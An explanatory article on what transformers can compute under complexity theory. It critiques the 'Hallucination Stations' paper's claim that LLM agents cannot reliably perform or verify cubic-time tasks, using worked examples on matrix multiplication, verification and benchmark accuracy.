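# The Sikka paper on the limits of LLM agents and the theory of what transformers can compute

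## How a transformer computes, and how complexity theory measures it

Nearly every large language model in use is a transformer, which is a kind of neural network. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how the time, memory or other resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Since about 2019, researchers have used this theory to study which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible settings. The question reached a wider public in January 2026, when the press covered *Hallucination Stations* (2025). In that paper, Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue that language models, and agents built on them, cannot carry out or check tasks above a certain complexity.

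### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Suppose the input has N tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The N vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in N vectors and outputs N vectors of the same length, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a short survey.

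A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, each position uses only its own value and those of earlier positions. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately.

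After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of these tokens, often with some randomness, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is a forward pass, or pass, and yields one token.

A model's design fixes its number of layers, regardless of the input's length. A model with 80 layers processes ten tokens or a hundred thousand tokens through the same 80 layers. The amount of arithmetic does grow with the input. Attention scores each of the N positions against up to N positions, and each score takes about d multiplications, so attention in one layer takes on the order of N² × d operations. That count doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. A thousand tokens of small talk and a thousand tokens stating a hard scheduling puzzle go through the same multiplications,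 and the model can't spend extra time on the puzzle within the pass.

### One pass, chain of thought, agents

How well a model can add a column of numbers depends a good deal on how people run it. In one pass, it has to produce the answer as the next token.

With a chain of thought, the model writes tokens and reads them back before it answers. When adding a list, for example, it might write a running total after each number. Data flow only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed at the top can return to the bottom only as a token added to the input of the next pass. An 80-layer model that writes a hundred tokens can therefore put a calculation through about 8,000 layers in a row. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare each written token to the state that a recurrent network, an older design, carries from one step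 to the next.

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use memory or tools between calls. To add a column of numbers, the program can pass them to a calculator, or keep subtotals in a file and begin the next call with a fresh prompt. The whole job then doesn't have to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. Other software, which isn't limited to a fixed number of layers, also does part of the computing. So a proof about one pass through a network doesn't automatically apply to an agent built on the same network.

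### Time, depth, space and tokens

One person adding eight numbers from the column one by one does seven additions, and each has to wait for the one before. Four people could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the four subtotals in pairs, then add the last two. This also takes seven additions, but only three rounds. With 1,024 numbers, both methods take 1,023 additions, but adding one by one takes 1,023 rounds, while adding all the pairs in each round at once takes ten.

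The total number of additions is the time a single worker needs. The number of rounds is the parallel depth, the time needed with unlimited workers. Space is how much must be remembered during the computation. The slow method needs less of it, because it keeps only a running total and its current position in the column, while the pairs method has 512 subtotals after its first round. A fourth resource, the number of tokens written, matters particularly for language models. A model produces over a thousand numbers if it writes out every running total, but only one if it gives just the result. Merrill and Sabharwal treat the number of tokens written as a resource comparable to time or space.

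Depth also depends on what counts as a single step. The pairs method needs ten rounds because each addition takes two numbers. Attention averages a whole column of N values in one step, and multiplying that average by N gives the sum. Adding numbers therefore illustrates depth reasonably well, but it is a poor example of something one pass cannot do.

### The complexity classes

Theorists measure parallel depth with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit, such as the AND of its inputs. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists usually also require a simple procedure that produces the circuit for any n. Without that requirement, a family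 could have the answers to uncomputable questions built into its circuits.

A transformer resembles a circuit of constant depth because it has a fixed number of layers, each doing a lot in parallel. What such a circuit can compute depends on its gates. For example, PARITY is the problem of deciding whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Constant-depth circuits of reasonable size provably cannot solve it with AND, OR and NOT gates alone, but they can if they also have majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Padding a majority gate with constant 0s or 1s makes it test whether the string has at least k 1s, for any chosen k. A single layer of n such gates, one for each k, is enough to determine the number of 1s. That number is odd exactly when, for some odd k, the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails, which a few more layers can check.

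The classes below are sets of yes-or-no problems. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What a solution may use | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, constant depth, polynomial size | Checking the sum of two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | PARITY |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs, polynomial size, depth that grows with log n | Evaluating a formula made of true, false, and, or, not |
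| L | A step-by-step computer whose memory, apart from the input, grows with log n | Deciding whether a route joins two towns on a map of two-way roads |
| P | A step-by-step computer and a polynomial number of steps | Deciding whether some if-then rules lead from given facts to a given conclusion |
| NP | A polynomial number of steps to check a proposed solution that supports a "yes" | Deciding whether a social network contains k people who are all friends with each other |

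Logarithmic memory can hold a few counters and place markers, because pointing to one position among a million takes only 20 bits.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Someone at Facebook can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Other problems of the same kind are colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, and deciding whether a salesman's tour of given cities can stay under a given length. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

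Each class contains the ones before it. For transformers, the chain that matters most is AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ P, where ⊆ means "is contained in, and may be equal to". NC1 sits between TC0 and L, and NP contains P. Theorists have proved that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because PARITY is in TC0 but not in AC0. They have not proved that any of the later steps is strict. Hardly anyone believes that TC0 = P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has ruled it out. If it were true, constant depth would suffice for every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

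Less is known about these classes than a newcomer would guess. Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026), in *Applicative theories can count*, note that nobody knows whether the functions in NC1 differ from those in the counting hierarchy, which contains all of NP. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong bounds are missing even for majority-type circuits of depth three. One exception is the permanent, whose formula is that of a matrix's determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues report in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) that the permanent provably lies outside TC0, at least for circuits that a simple procedure can produce.

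In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that this doesn't separate the classes in the table because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. P versus NP is also still open.

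Most impossibility results about transformers are conditional for this reason. Researchers prove that one pass stays inside TC0, then show that some task is among the hardest in NC1 or in P. If TC0 is smaller than that class, one pass cannot do the task. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 is smaller, but the results still depend on that assumption.

### What the theorems assume

An upper bound limits what a model can compute, and a lower bound is the least amount of some resource needed to solve a problem. Both concern the worst case over inputs of every length. "One pass cannot solve this problem" means that no single model of fixed depth gets every input right at every length. The theorem still allows a model to answer correctly on every input of up to a thousand tokens, or on 99 per cent of inputs at any length.

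Strobl and colleagues give two reasons for studying infinitely many input lengths even though real context windows are finite. First, if one fixes a maximum length, every problem becomes a finite list of questions and answers, and many of the distinctions between classes vanish. Second, the maximum keeps rising, and they cite the 128,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The first reason explains why theorists work as they do, but a user can't infer from it that trouble will occur at any particular length. That requires a count of layers and tokens at the length in question, or an experiment.

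Theoretical results also depend on the precision assumed for the numbers inside a network. If those numbers could have infinitely many digits, a single one could hold unlimited information, and the model would appear far more powerful in theory than any real machine. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. With fixed precision, when attention spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, each token's weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough, which happens at about 34 million tokens in one common 16-bit format. Under fixed precision, one pass drops to AC0, so it cannot even take a majority vote over inputs of every length.

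Many researchers therefore assume log precision, meaning that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use this assumption because it gives just enough precision to represent a position in the sequence or a sum across positions. With a chain of thought, the length includes the tokens the model has written. Under log precision, one pass stays within TC⁰, and Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, showed that this holds even at precision far beyond anything practical. The choice of precision matters less for this upper bound than for proofs that a transformer *can* do something, since those proofs need enough precision to keep track of positions.

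All of this concerns expressivity, which is what a model could compute with the best possible weights. Whether training finds those weights is a separate question, called learnability. An upper bound on expressivity applies to every model of the given design, however much data and money went into it. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them, as PARITY shows. Strobl and colleagues list a 2022 construction by Chiang and Cholak of a transformer that solves PARITY in one pass, using position vectors chosen for the task. They also cite 2020 experiments in which Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on PARITY, and the networks failed to learn it for strings of 2 to 50 bits.

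## The Sikka argument: from the cost of one token to a limit on agents

Varin Sikka, of Stanford University, and his father Vishal Sikka, of Vianai Systems, posted the six-page paper *Hallucination Stations* on 10 July 2025. They revised it on 11 and 15 July and noted that they would submit it to AAAI-26, an AI conference. Vishal Sikka is a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP and studied under John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The paper got little attention until 23 January 2026, when Wired and Gizmodo covered it.

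The coverage was mostly about agents. Gizmodo's headline was "AI Agents Are Poised to Hit A Mathematical Wall, Study Finds" (quoted in Arnold 2026, *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*). Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, repeated what Vishal Sikka had told Wired: "There is no way they can be reliable." Sikka also agreed with Wired's interviewer that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. But in the same interview he said the limitation applied to "a pure LLM" and added that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Agents have such components, so it matters whether the proof also covers LLMs combined with them.

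### From one formula to a theorem

The argument starts from the amount of computation needed to run a transformer. For N tokens and vectors of length d, Sikka and Sikka put that amount at O(N² · d), meaning it grows no faster than N² × d, up to a constant factor. They note that a fuller formula has a second term, N × d², but drop it on the grounds that N is usually much larger than d.

Their intuition, as they call it, is that if a prompt describes a task whose complexity is higher than O(N² · d), the model cannot carry it out correctly, because no task can be finished in fewer steps than it requires. Their examples are listing every string of a given length, multiplying two matrices, and checking that a traveling salesman's tour is the shortest possible.

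Theorem 1 turns the intuition into a general claim. Suppose a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n, the size of the task, is smaller than N. Then, according to the theorem, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The condition is evidently meant to cover tasks that take at least cubic time, although O(n³) literally covers every task that takes at most cubic time, including adding a column of numbers.

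The two-sentence proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one. Sikka and Sikka conclude that models will fail at any task that requires more than O(N² · d) time, including their own examples. A corollary extends the claim to a second agent that checks the first agent's work on a task of cubic complexity. The second agent has the same limit as the first, and Sikka and Sikka assume that checking would in general take at least cubic time too, so they conclude that the second agent cannot do it reliably.

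The Sikka paper uses "hallucinate" in two senses. In the introduction, the word covers spurious, incorrect or nonsensical output, which is how most people use it. The discussion widens it to include correct answers that the model reached without properly carrying out the task, so a model that finds a shortcut to the right answer could still count as hallucinating. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's output presumably cares about the narrower meaning.

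### What the 109 billion operations are

To illustrate the amount of computation involved, Sikka and Sikka ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on prompts of 17 tokens. One prompt asks for an explanation of renewable energy, and another asks for a solution to a quadratic equation. They report that the model performs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations on any input of this length.

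This model's vectors have 3,072 entries, so their formula, N² × d, gives 17² × 3,072, or 887,808. The reported count is about 123,000 times larger. The O notation may omit a constant factor, but most of the difference here comes from the term they dropped.

Nearly all the work in processing a short prompt is multiplication by the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The model has about 3.21 billion weights, and each token is processed with practically all of them. By the usual convention, one multiplication and the addition that goes with it count as two operations. A calculator posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, uses the same convention. For 17 tokens, two operations per weight come to about 109 billion operations, almost exactly the reported figure.

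| Part of the computation, for 17 tokens | Operations |
|---|---|
| N² × d | 0.9 million |
| Attention scores and weighted averages, all 28 layers | 99 million |
| Multiplication by the weights | 109,228 million |
| Total that Sikka and Sikka report | 109,243 million |

The second row is the part that grows with N². It takes 4 × N² × d operations per layer, and at this length it is less than 0.1% of the total. The reported figure is only 16 million operations above the count for the weight multiplications, so the measurement seems to have left out most of the quadratic part.

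In this model, though, the quadratic part overtakes the rest once the prompt reaches somewhere between 19,000 and 37,000 tokens, depending on whether the software skips the scores that a position would give to later positions. For a fixed model, the N² term eventually dominates as inputs grow, so the slip doesn't invalidate the theorem. But it is a problem for anyone who takes N² × d as the threshold for a real prompt, and Sikka and Sikka do suggest thinking of a model's "intelligence" as bounded by such a threshold.

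The Sikka paper cites a 2023 paper by Duman Keles and colleagues on how much computation attention takes as the source for the formula. The 2023 paper also proves a lower bound. If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is true, then no method computes attention in much less than quadratic time. The argument about agents doesn't depend on whether SETH is true, because it needs only an upper limit on what a pass can do, and a faster way of computing attention would only lower that limit.

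### What Hartmanis and Stearns proved

The time hierarchy theorem confirms that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. The now-standard form, which Stearns and Fred Hennie proved in 1966, requires the larger time limit to grow faster than the smaller one multiplied by its own logarithm. Cubic time easily meets this condition relative to quadratic time.

The proof constructs a problem, D, that every fast program gets wrong. The input to D is the text of a program, followed by enough blanks to bring the length to n. The correct answer is "no" if a simulation of that program on this same input finishes within n^2.5 steps and answers "yes". Otherwise, the correct answer is "yes".

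D is solvable in cubic time, since the simulation stops after n^2.5 steps, but no program solves it in quadratic time. If one did, we could run it on its own text, with enough blanks for it to finish within the simulation's limit. By the definition of D, the correct answer would be the opposite of the program's answer, so the program would be wrong.

This is an impossibility proof with no unproved assumptions. But D is constructed only to defeat fast programs, so its hardness implies nothing about scheduling flights or reconciling invoices. To apply the theorem to a particular task, one would have to prove separately that every possible method for that task takes more than quadratic time. Sikka and Sikka write as though this had been proved for their own examples, but it doesn't follow from the hierarchy theorem, and they offer no other proof.

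"Unavoidably" does not follow either, since a worst-case result like this one allows right answers on most inputs. A program can also decline to answer. Landymore reports that OpenAI researchers made this point about hallucination in a September 2025 paper, which conceded that accuracy would never reach 100 per cent but noted that models "can abstain when uncertain". A model with a strict limit on its computation could still flag a task as too big for it.

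### A slow method is not a hard problem

The time a known method takes to solve a problem is an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, because someone may later find a faster method or may already have found one.

A shop owner with a list of daily profits and losses over n days might want to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total. The obvious method adds up every possible run separately. For 1,000 days that takes about 167 million additions, and the number grows with n³. A better method goes through the list once. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and records the highest total so far. This takes 1,000 additions and a couple of thousand comparisons. The problem is therefore linear, and Theorem 1 does not show that a language model must fail at it, although someone who knew only the first method might call the task cubic and conclude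 that it does.

The proof of Theorem 1 also moves from a time limit in terms of N, the length of the whole prompt, to a difficulty in terms of n, the size of the task, without comparing the two. Suppose the 1,000 daily figures take up one token each. One pass of Llama-3.2-3B over them takes more than 6 trillion operations, tens of thousands of times what even the slow cubic method needs. The cubic method would need more operations than the pass only for lists of more than a million numbers, and the model's context window holds about 131,000 tokens. So for every list that fits, a single pass takes more operations than the cubic method.

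That means counting operations cannot show that the model will fail. It doesn't prove that the pass gets the answer right either, because a network has a fixed number of layers, each with a fixed computation, and so can't perform its operations in just any order. To show that the model will fail, one has to look at how the operations depend on each other.

Experiments give another reason not to use a problem's running time to predict whether models will struggle with it. In *LLM Complexity*, which doesn't address the Sikka paper, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models twelve standard problems on lists of 10 to 100 numbers, without tools. The problems ranged from sorting, which is fast, to subset sum, the NP-hard problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target. They ranked the problems by worst-case running time and by how many tokens the models wrote,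 then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The five models scored between 0.008 and 0.213.

With lists of 80 numbers, one of the larger models needed more tokens to reach 50 per cent accuracy on sorting than on subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting makes a model write out a long list, with a chance of error at every item, while in a search problem it can often guess which few candidates are worth trying. They also built a measure of difficulty from how accuracy rises with the number of tokens allowed, and looked for the weighting of required output length, running time and working memory that best reproduced its ranking. Output length got about half the weight in every model, running time got between 0 and 20 per cent, and working memory got the rest.

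Twelve problems is a small sample, and the lists came from random generators, which rarely produce the worst case. All of these results are compatible with a theorem about the worst case. But the jobs a company considers giving an agent are closer to the random lists, and for those the classical running time seems to be a poor guide.

### One token is not an answer

The software engineer Hillel Wayne made the central objection in a thread about *Hallucination Stations* on Lobsters, a forum for programmers. A processor does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. By the paper's reasoning, Wayne wrote, it could never sort a list, because longer lists take more work to sort. The mistake is to compare the work done in one cycle with the work needed for the whole job. A language model also does a limited amount of work per token, but it can write many tokens.

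For the renewable-energy prompt, the 109 billion operations cover only reading the prompt and producing the first token of the answer. If the software stores the intermediate results, as it normally does, each further token takes about 6.4 billion. An explanation of 500 tokens then takes some 3.3 trillion operations in total, thirty times the figure in the paper. A model that answers the quadratic equation with a bare number stops after a token or two, so it uses far fewer operations, even though the two prompts take the same number per pass.

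Sikka and Sikka correctly describe models as writing one token at a time, but they compare the total computation a task requires with O(N² · d), where N is the length of the prompt. For reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, they say they intuitively don't believe the extra tokens close the gap, because each step still performs the same limited amount of computation and the budgets for such tokens are too small. They leave a more rigorous analysis to later work. The second reason implies that the number of tokens matters, but Theorem 1 does not account for it.

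A model working alone can perform only a limited number of operations. If Llama-3.2-3B filled its whole context window of 131,072 tokens, it would perform roughly 3.8 quadrillion operations, about 35,000 times the published count. Without outside help, it cannot complete a task that provably needs more. Wayne's conclusion that enough predictions would eventually solve any problem a computer can solve therefore holds only if the model has room for all those predictions or can store intermediate results elsewhere.

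The paper gives even less support for extending the limit from models to agents. Sikka and Sikka argue that any task for a model can also be a task for an agent, so the tasks that are too complex for the model are too complex for the agent. This leaves out the agent's other software and its repeated calls to the model. Later they write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But a program that calls one model a hundred times does as much computing as a program that calls a hundred copies once each. If the hundred copies can get past the limit, it is hard to see why the one model called repeatedly couldn't.

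The corollary about checking has these same gaps and one more. Wayne objects that it confuses the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to verify a solution. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors is slow by every widely known method for ordinary computers, but anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. The example Sikka and Sikka chose, the shortest tour, is hard to check as well as to solve, but it doesn't support their general statement that checking a cubic task takes at least cubic time.

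### The version that holds

A narrower theorem can be rescued from all this. It concerns yes-or-no problems and a model that has to answer in one pass.

The time hierarchy theorem is about the steps of an ordinary computer, so the argument still needs a way to translate a network's operations into those steps. Merrill and Sabharwal provide one for a transformer with log precision that reads n tokens and then writes t more before its answer. They show that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, can reproduce the whole computation in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no intermediate tokens, that is about n² steps.

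D can't be solved in that time. So any transformer of fixed size, however well trained, gets some inputs to D wrong if it has to answer in one pass. Some problems solvable in cubic time are therefore beyond every such model in one pass. Unlike the usual results about TC0, this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

The result is also rather weak. The same proof applies to every program that always stops within quadratic time, including spell checkers and simple sorting routines, and it doesn't show that those programs are unreliable. It uses nothing specific to transformers, such as their fixed number of layers. The limit also loosens once the model can write intermediate tokens. With n² of them, Merrill and Sabharwal's bound rises to about n⁴ steps, which is more than D needs, so the proof no longer rules anything out for D.

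## Multiplying two matrices: counting operations against the size of the prompt

Besides the artificial problem D, Sikka and Sikka argue from a task that computers do all the time, multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). To find the entry in row i and column j of the product, one multiplies each number in row i of the first matrix by its counterpart in column j of the second, then adds the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, which makes n³ in all. A model performs only a quadratic number of operations, so by Theorem 1 it has to fail.

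### What the prompt already contains

Multiplying the matrices takes a number of operations cubic in n, the number of rows, whereas the model's computation is quadratic in N, the number of tokens. The prompt has to contain both matrices, and each of their 2n² entries takes up at least one token, so N is at least 2n². Therefore n³ is at most (N/2)^1.5, which is always less than N².

| Rows and columns (n) | Tokens in the prompt (N), at least | Multiplications (n³) | N² |
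|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 125 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1 million | 400 million |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 1 billion | 4 trillion |

N² is at least 4n times the number of multiplications, so the gap widens as the matrices grow. The full threshold, N² × d, is 3,072 times N² for Llama-3.2-3B. Entries with many digits don't change the comparison, because at one token per digit they raise N² and the number of single-digit multiplications by the same factor.

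Sikka and Sikka also allow multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix, which takes m × n × p multiplications. That equals the number of entries in the first matrix times the number in the second, divided by n. Since the two matrices together have at most N entries, the number of multiplications can't exceed N²/4, whatever their shapes.

A model working alone first runs out of space in its context window. Llama-3.2-3B's window of 131,072 tokens holds two 256 × 256 matrices and nothing else. If the product has to fit as well, the limit is about 209 × 209. Sikka and Sikka instead say the model fails when m, n and p exceed its vocabulary size, the number of different tokens it has, which is about 128,000 for this model. Two square matrices of that size would have 33 billion entries, too many for the model to read. Vocabulary size doesn't determine when the model fails, since ten digits are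 enough to write any whole number.

The count depends on the prompt listing the entries. A prompt could instead describe the matrices by a rule, such as "the entry in row i and column j is i + j", and a few dozen tokens could then specify a product of any size. In that case, the obstacle is the length of the answer.

The same counting applies to the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which Sikka and Sikka list among their cubic tasks. It finds the shortest route between every pair of places in a network. For each place k and each pair of places, it checks whether going through k is shorter than the best route found so far, so a network of n places takes n³ checks. A full table of direct distances has n² entries, so 100 places need at least 10,000 tokens. The algorithm then makes a million checks, while N² is at least 100 million.

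Road maps support Sikka and Sikka's argument better, because most pairs of towns have no direct road and the prompt can leave them out. With 1,000 towns and 1,500 roads, at three tokens per road, N is about 4,500 and N² is about 20 million. Floyd–Warshall's billion checks exceed N² but are well below N² × d, which is about 62 billion for Llama-3.2-3B. Floyd–Warshall is also a poor method for such a map, because Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from one town at a time, produces the same table in tens of millions of steps.

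### Cubic is the cost of the schoolbook method

Matrix multiplication itself has faster methods too. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen cut each matrix into four blocks. The schoolbook method then multiplies eight pairs of blocks, but Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and some extra additions. If the method is repeated inside each block, down to single numbers, the number of operations grows as about n^2.81. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

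The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method's operation count can approach. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that it can't be below 2, because any method has to output n² entries. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound of 2.371177. Li (2026) points out in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that this improves on a bound from 1990 only in the third decimal place.

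OpenAI then settled the question with AI-generated proofs. On 2 October 2026 it released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released a proof that it is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI also wrote the result in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean version, and two separate checkers accepted it (Go Check Yourself, 2026, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*).

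The proof of the upper bound relies on a fast way to multiply polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients takes a × b multiplications with the method taught in school. But a + b − 1 are enough if we evaluate both polynomials at that many points, multiply the values at each point and reconstruct the product from the results. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a human-written version of the proof, which builds matrix products from polynomial products. Maier expects no effect on practical computing, since the result concerns how the number of operations grows as the matrices become very large.

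The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices has been known since 1969 to grow more slowly than n³, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover the paper's own example. Since n² is N/2, where N is the length of the prompt, the number of operations grows roughly as N^1.125, only a little faster than the prompt itself.

### Why a fixed number of layers is no obstacle in principle

A network with a fixed number of layers could still fail at a task that takes few operations if those operations had to happen one after another. Most steps in matrix multiplication can happen in parallel. For two 100 × 100 matrices, all million multiplications can happen in one round, because none needs the result of another. Adding the products in pairs then takes seven more rounds.

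With majority gates, the number of rounds doesn't grow with n. Multiplying two binary numbers means adding up shifted copies of one of them, so every entry of the product is a sum of many binary numbers. To add 1,000 of these, a circuit can count the 1s in each column using the method that solves PARITY. Each count is at most 1,000 and fits in ten bits, so the circuit can rearrange the counts into ten numbers with the same total as the original 1,000. Constant-depth circuits can add so few numbers directly. Finding any given bit of the product is therefore a problem in TC0.

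The usual impossibility proofs therefore don't apply, but a given transformer may still be unable to multiply matrices in one pass per entry. It may have too few layers for the circuit the task needs, or vectors that are too small, and training may not produce the right weights.

Multiplying two numbers, which is also in TC0, shows how large the difference can be. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90 per cent of three-digit products right when they must answer without written reasoning, but that five-digit products were beyond the frontier models of the time. A five-digit product takes 25 single-digit multiplications and some carrying by the schoolbook method. Even a small model performs billions of operations per pass, so a shortage of operations can't explain the failures.

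### Checking a product without computing it

The corollary about checking also fails for matrices. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product in about n² steps.

Suppose someone says that A × B = C. The checker picks a random list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. Each of these three products takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n² and never computes A × B.

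For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 instead of 50.

| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |

A correct product always passes. Here the wrong entry is in the second column, so the check finds it whenever the second number in r is 1, which is half the time. For larger matrices, once all the random numbers except the one that multiplies a wrong entry are fixed, at most one value of that last number can make the errors in the row cancel out. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most one in two if the numbers are drawn from 0 and 1, and at most one in a million if they are drawn from the whole numbers between 1 and a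 million. For 100 × 100 matrices, the check takes 30,000 multiplications, while recomputing the product the schoolbook way takes a million.

An agent that can run code can multiply the two matrices with a few lines of it. A model without tools would still have to get tens of thousands of small calculations right, so its difficulty is accuracy.

### How accurately models multiply

*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) tested ten models between December 2025 and May 2026 with tools switched off. Each model had to multiply 20 pairs of matrices at each of three sizes and show its steps. Together the models got 199 of 200 products right at 3 × 3, 197 at 4 × 4 and 185 at 5 × 5. Six models made no mistakes at any size, and two Qwen models from Alibaba accounted for 13 of the 15 failures at 5 × 5.

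These matrices are tiny. With larger ones, the same error rate per entry makes an entirely correct product less likely. A 100 × 100 product has 10,000 entries. If a model gets one entry in 10,000 wrong on average, and the errors are independent, only about 37 per cent of its products will be entirely correct.

The same benchmark includes determinants, where a model has to compute a single number from one matrix. By Gaussian elimination, which simplifies the matrix row by row, a 5 × 5 determinant takes fewer operations than a 5 × 5 product. Yet the ten models got only 235 of 500 right. Many of the failures came from models that used a longer method, so Agarwal and colleagues told five models to use elimination. This barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, solved one problem in 19. Each step of elimination uses fractions from the steps before, so an early error makes the later results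 wrong too, whereas an error in one entry of a matrix product doesn't affect the other entries. How the operations depend on each other seems to matter more here than how many there are.

Long numbers cause similar trouble even with written reasoning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes multiplication in base 7, which is rare in training text. On six-digit problems, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights was right on the first attempt only 14 per cent of the time. Within 32 attempts, it got 84 per cent of the problems right at least once, so it could usually do the calculation, but a user couldn't have relied on any single answer.

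The errors also follow some patterns. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got a digit near the right-hand end wrong, they usually still got its parity (odd or even) right. Wrong digits further left tended to be off by one, as happens when someone forgets a carry.

Tools such as a calculator can raise accuracy a good deal if the model uses them properly. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of task, from basic arithmetic to Sudoku, and generated new problems for each test so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Without tools, the overall accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, dropped by 16.81 per cent, and that of the smaller GPT-5-nano by 43.95 per cent. A tool can also make weaker models less accurate. In a test on word problems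 with large numbers, reported in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a calculator corrected 10 of a Llama 3.2 model's answers but made it get 219 wrong that it had got right without one. The tool was generally reliable on plain multiplication, where the model only has to pass on two numbers and copy the result.

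## Tracking a series of swaps: what one pass through a fixed-depth model cannot do

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row, and someone reads out a list of N swaps, such as "swap the cups in positions 2 and 4". A person can follow the ball by remembering its position and updating it after each swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 easy steps. If each swap is one token, Sikka and Sikka's threshold for Llama-3.2-3B is 1,000² × 3,072, or about 3 billion operations, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect the model to fail. But a model with a fixed number of layers probably can't track the ball in one pass for every N, because each step depends on the one before.

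### Why one pass stays in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a log-precision transformer can compute only functions in TC0. They did this by rebuilding the transformer, layer by layer, as a constant-depth circuit.

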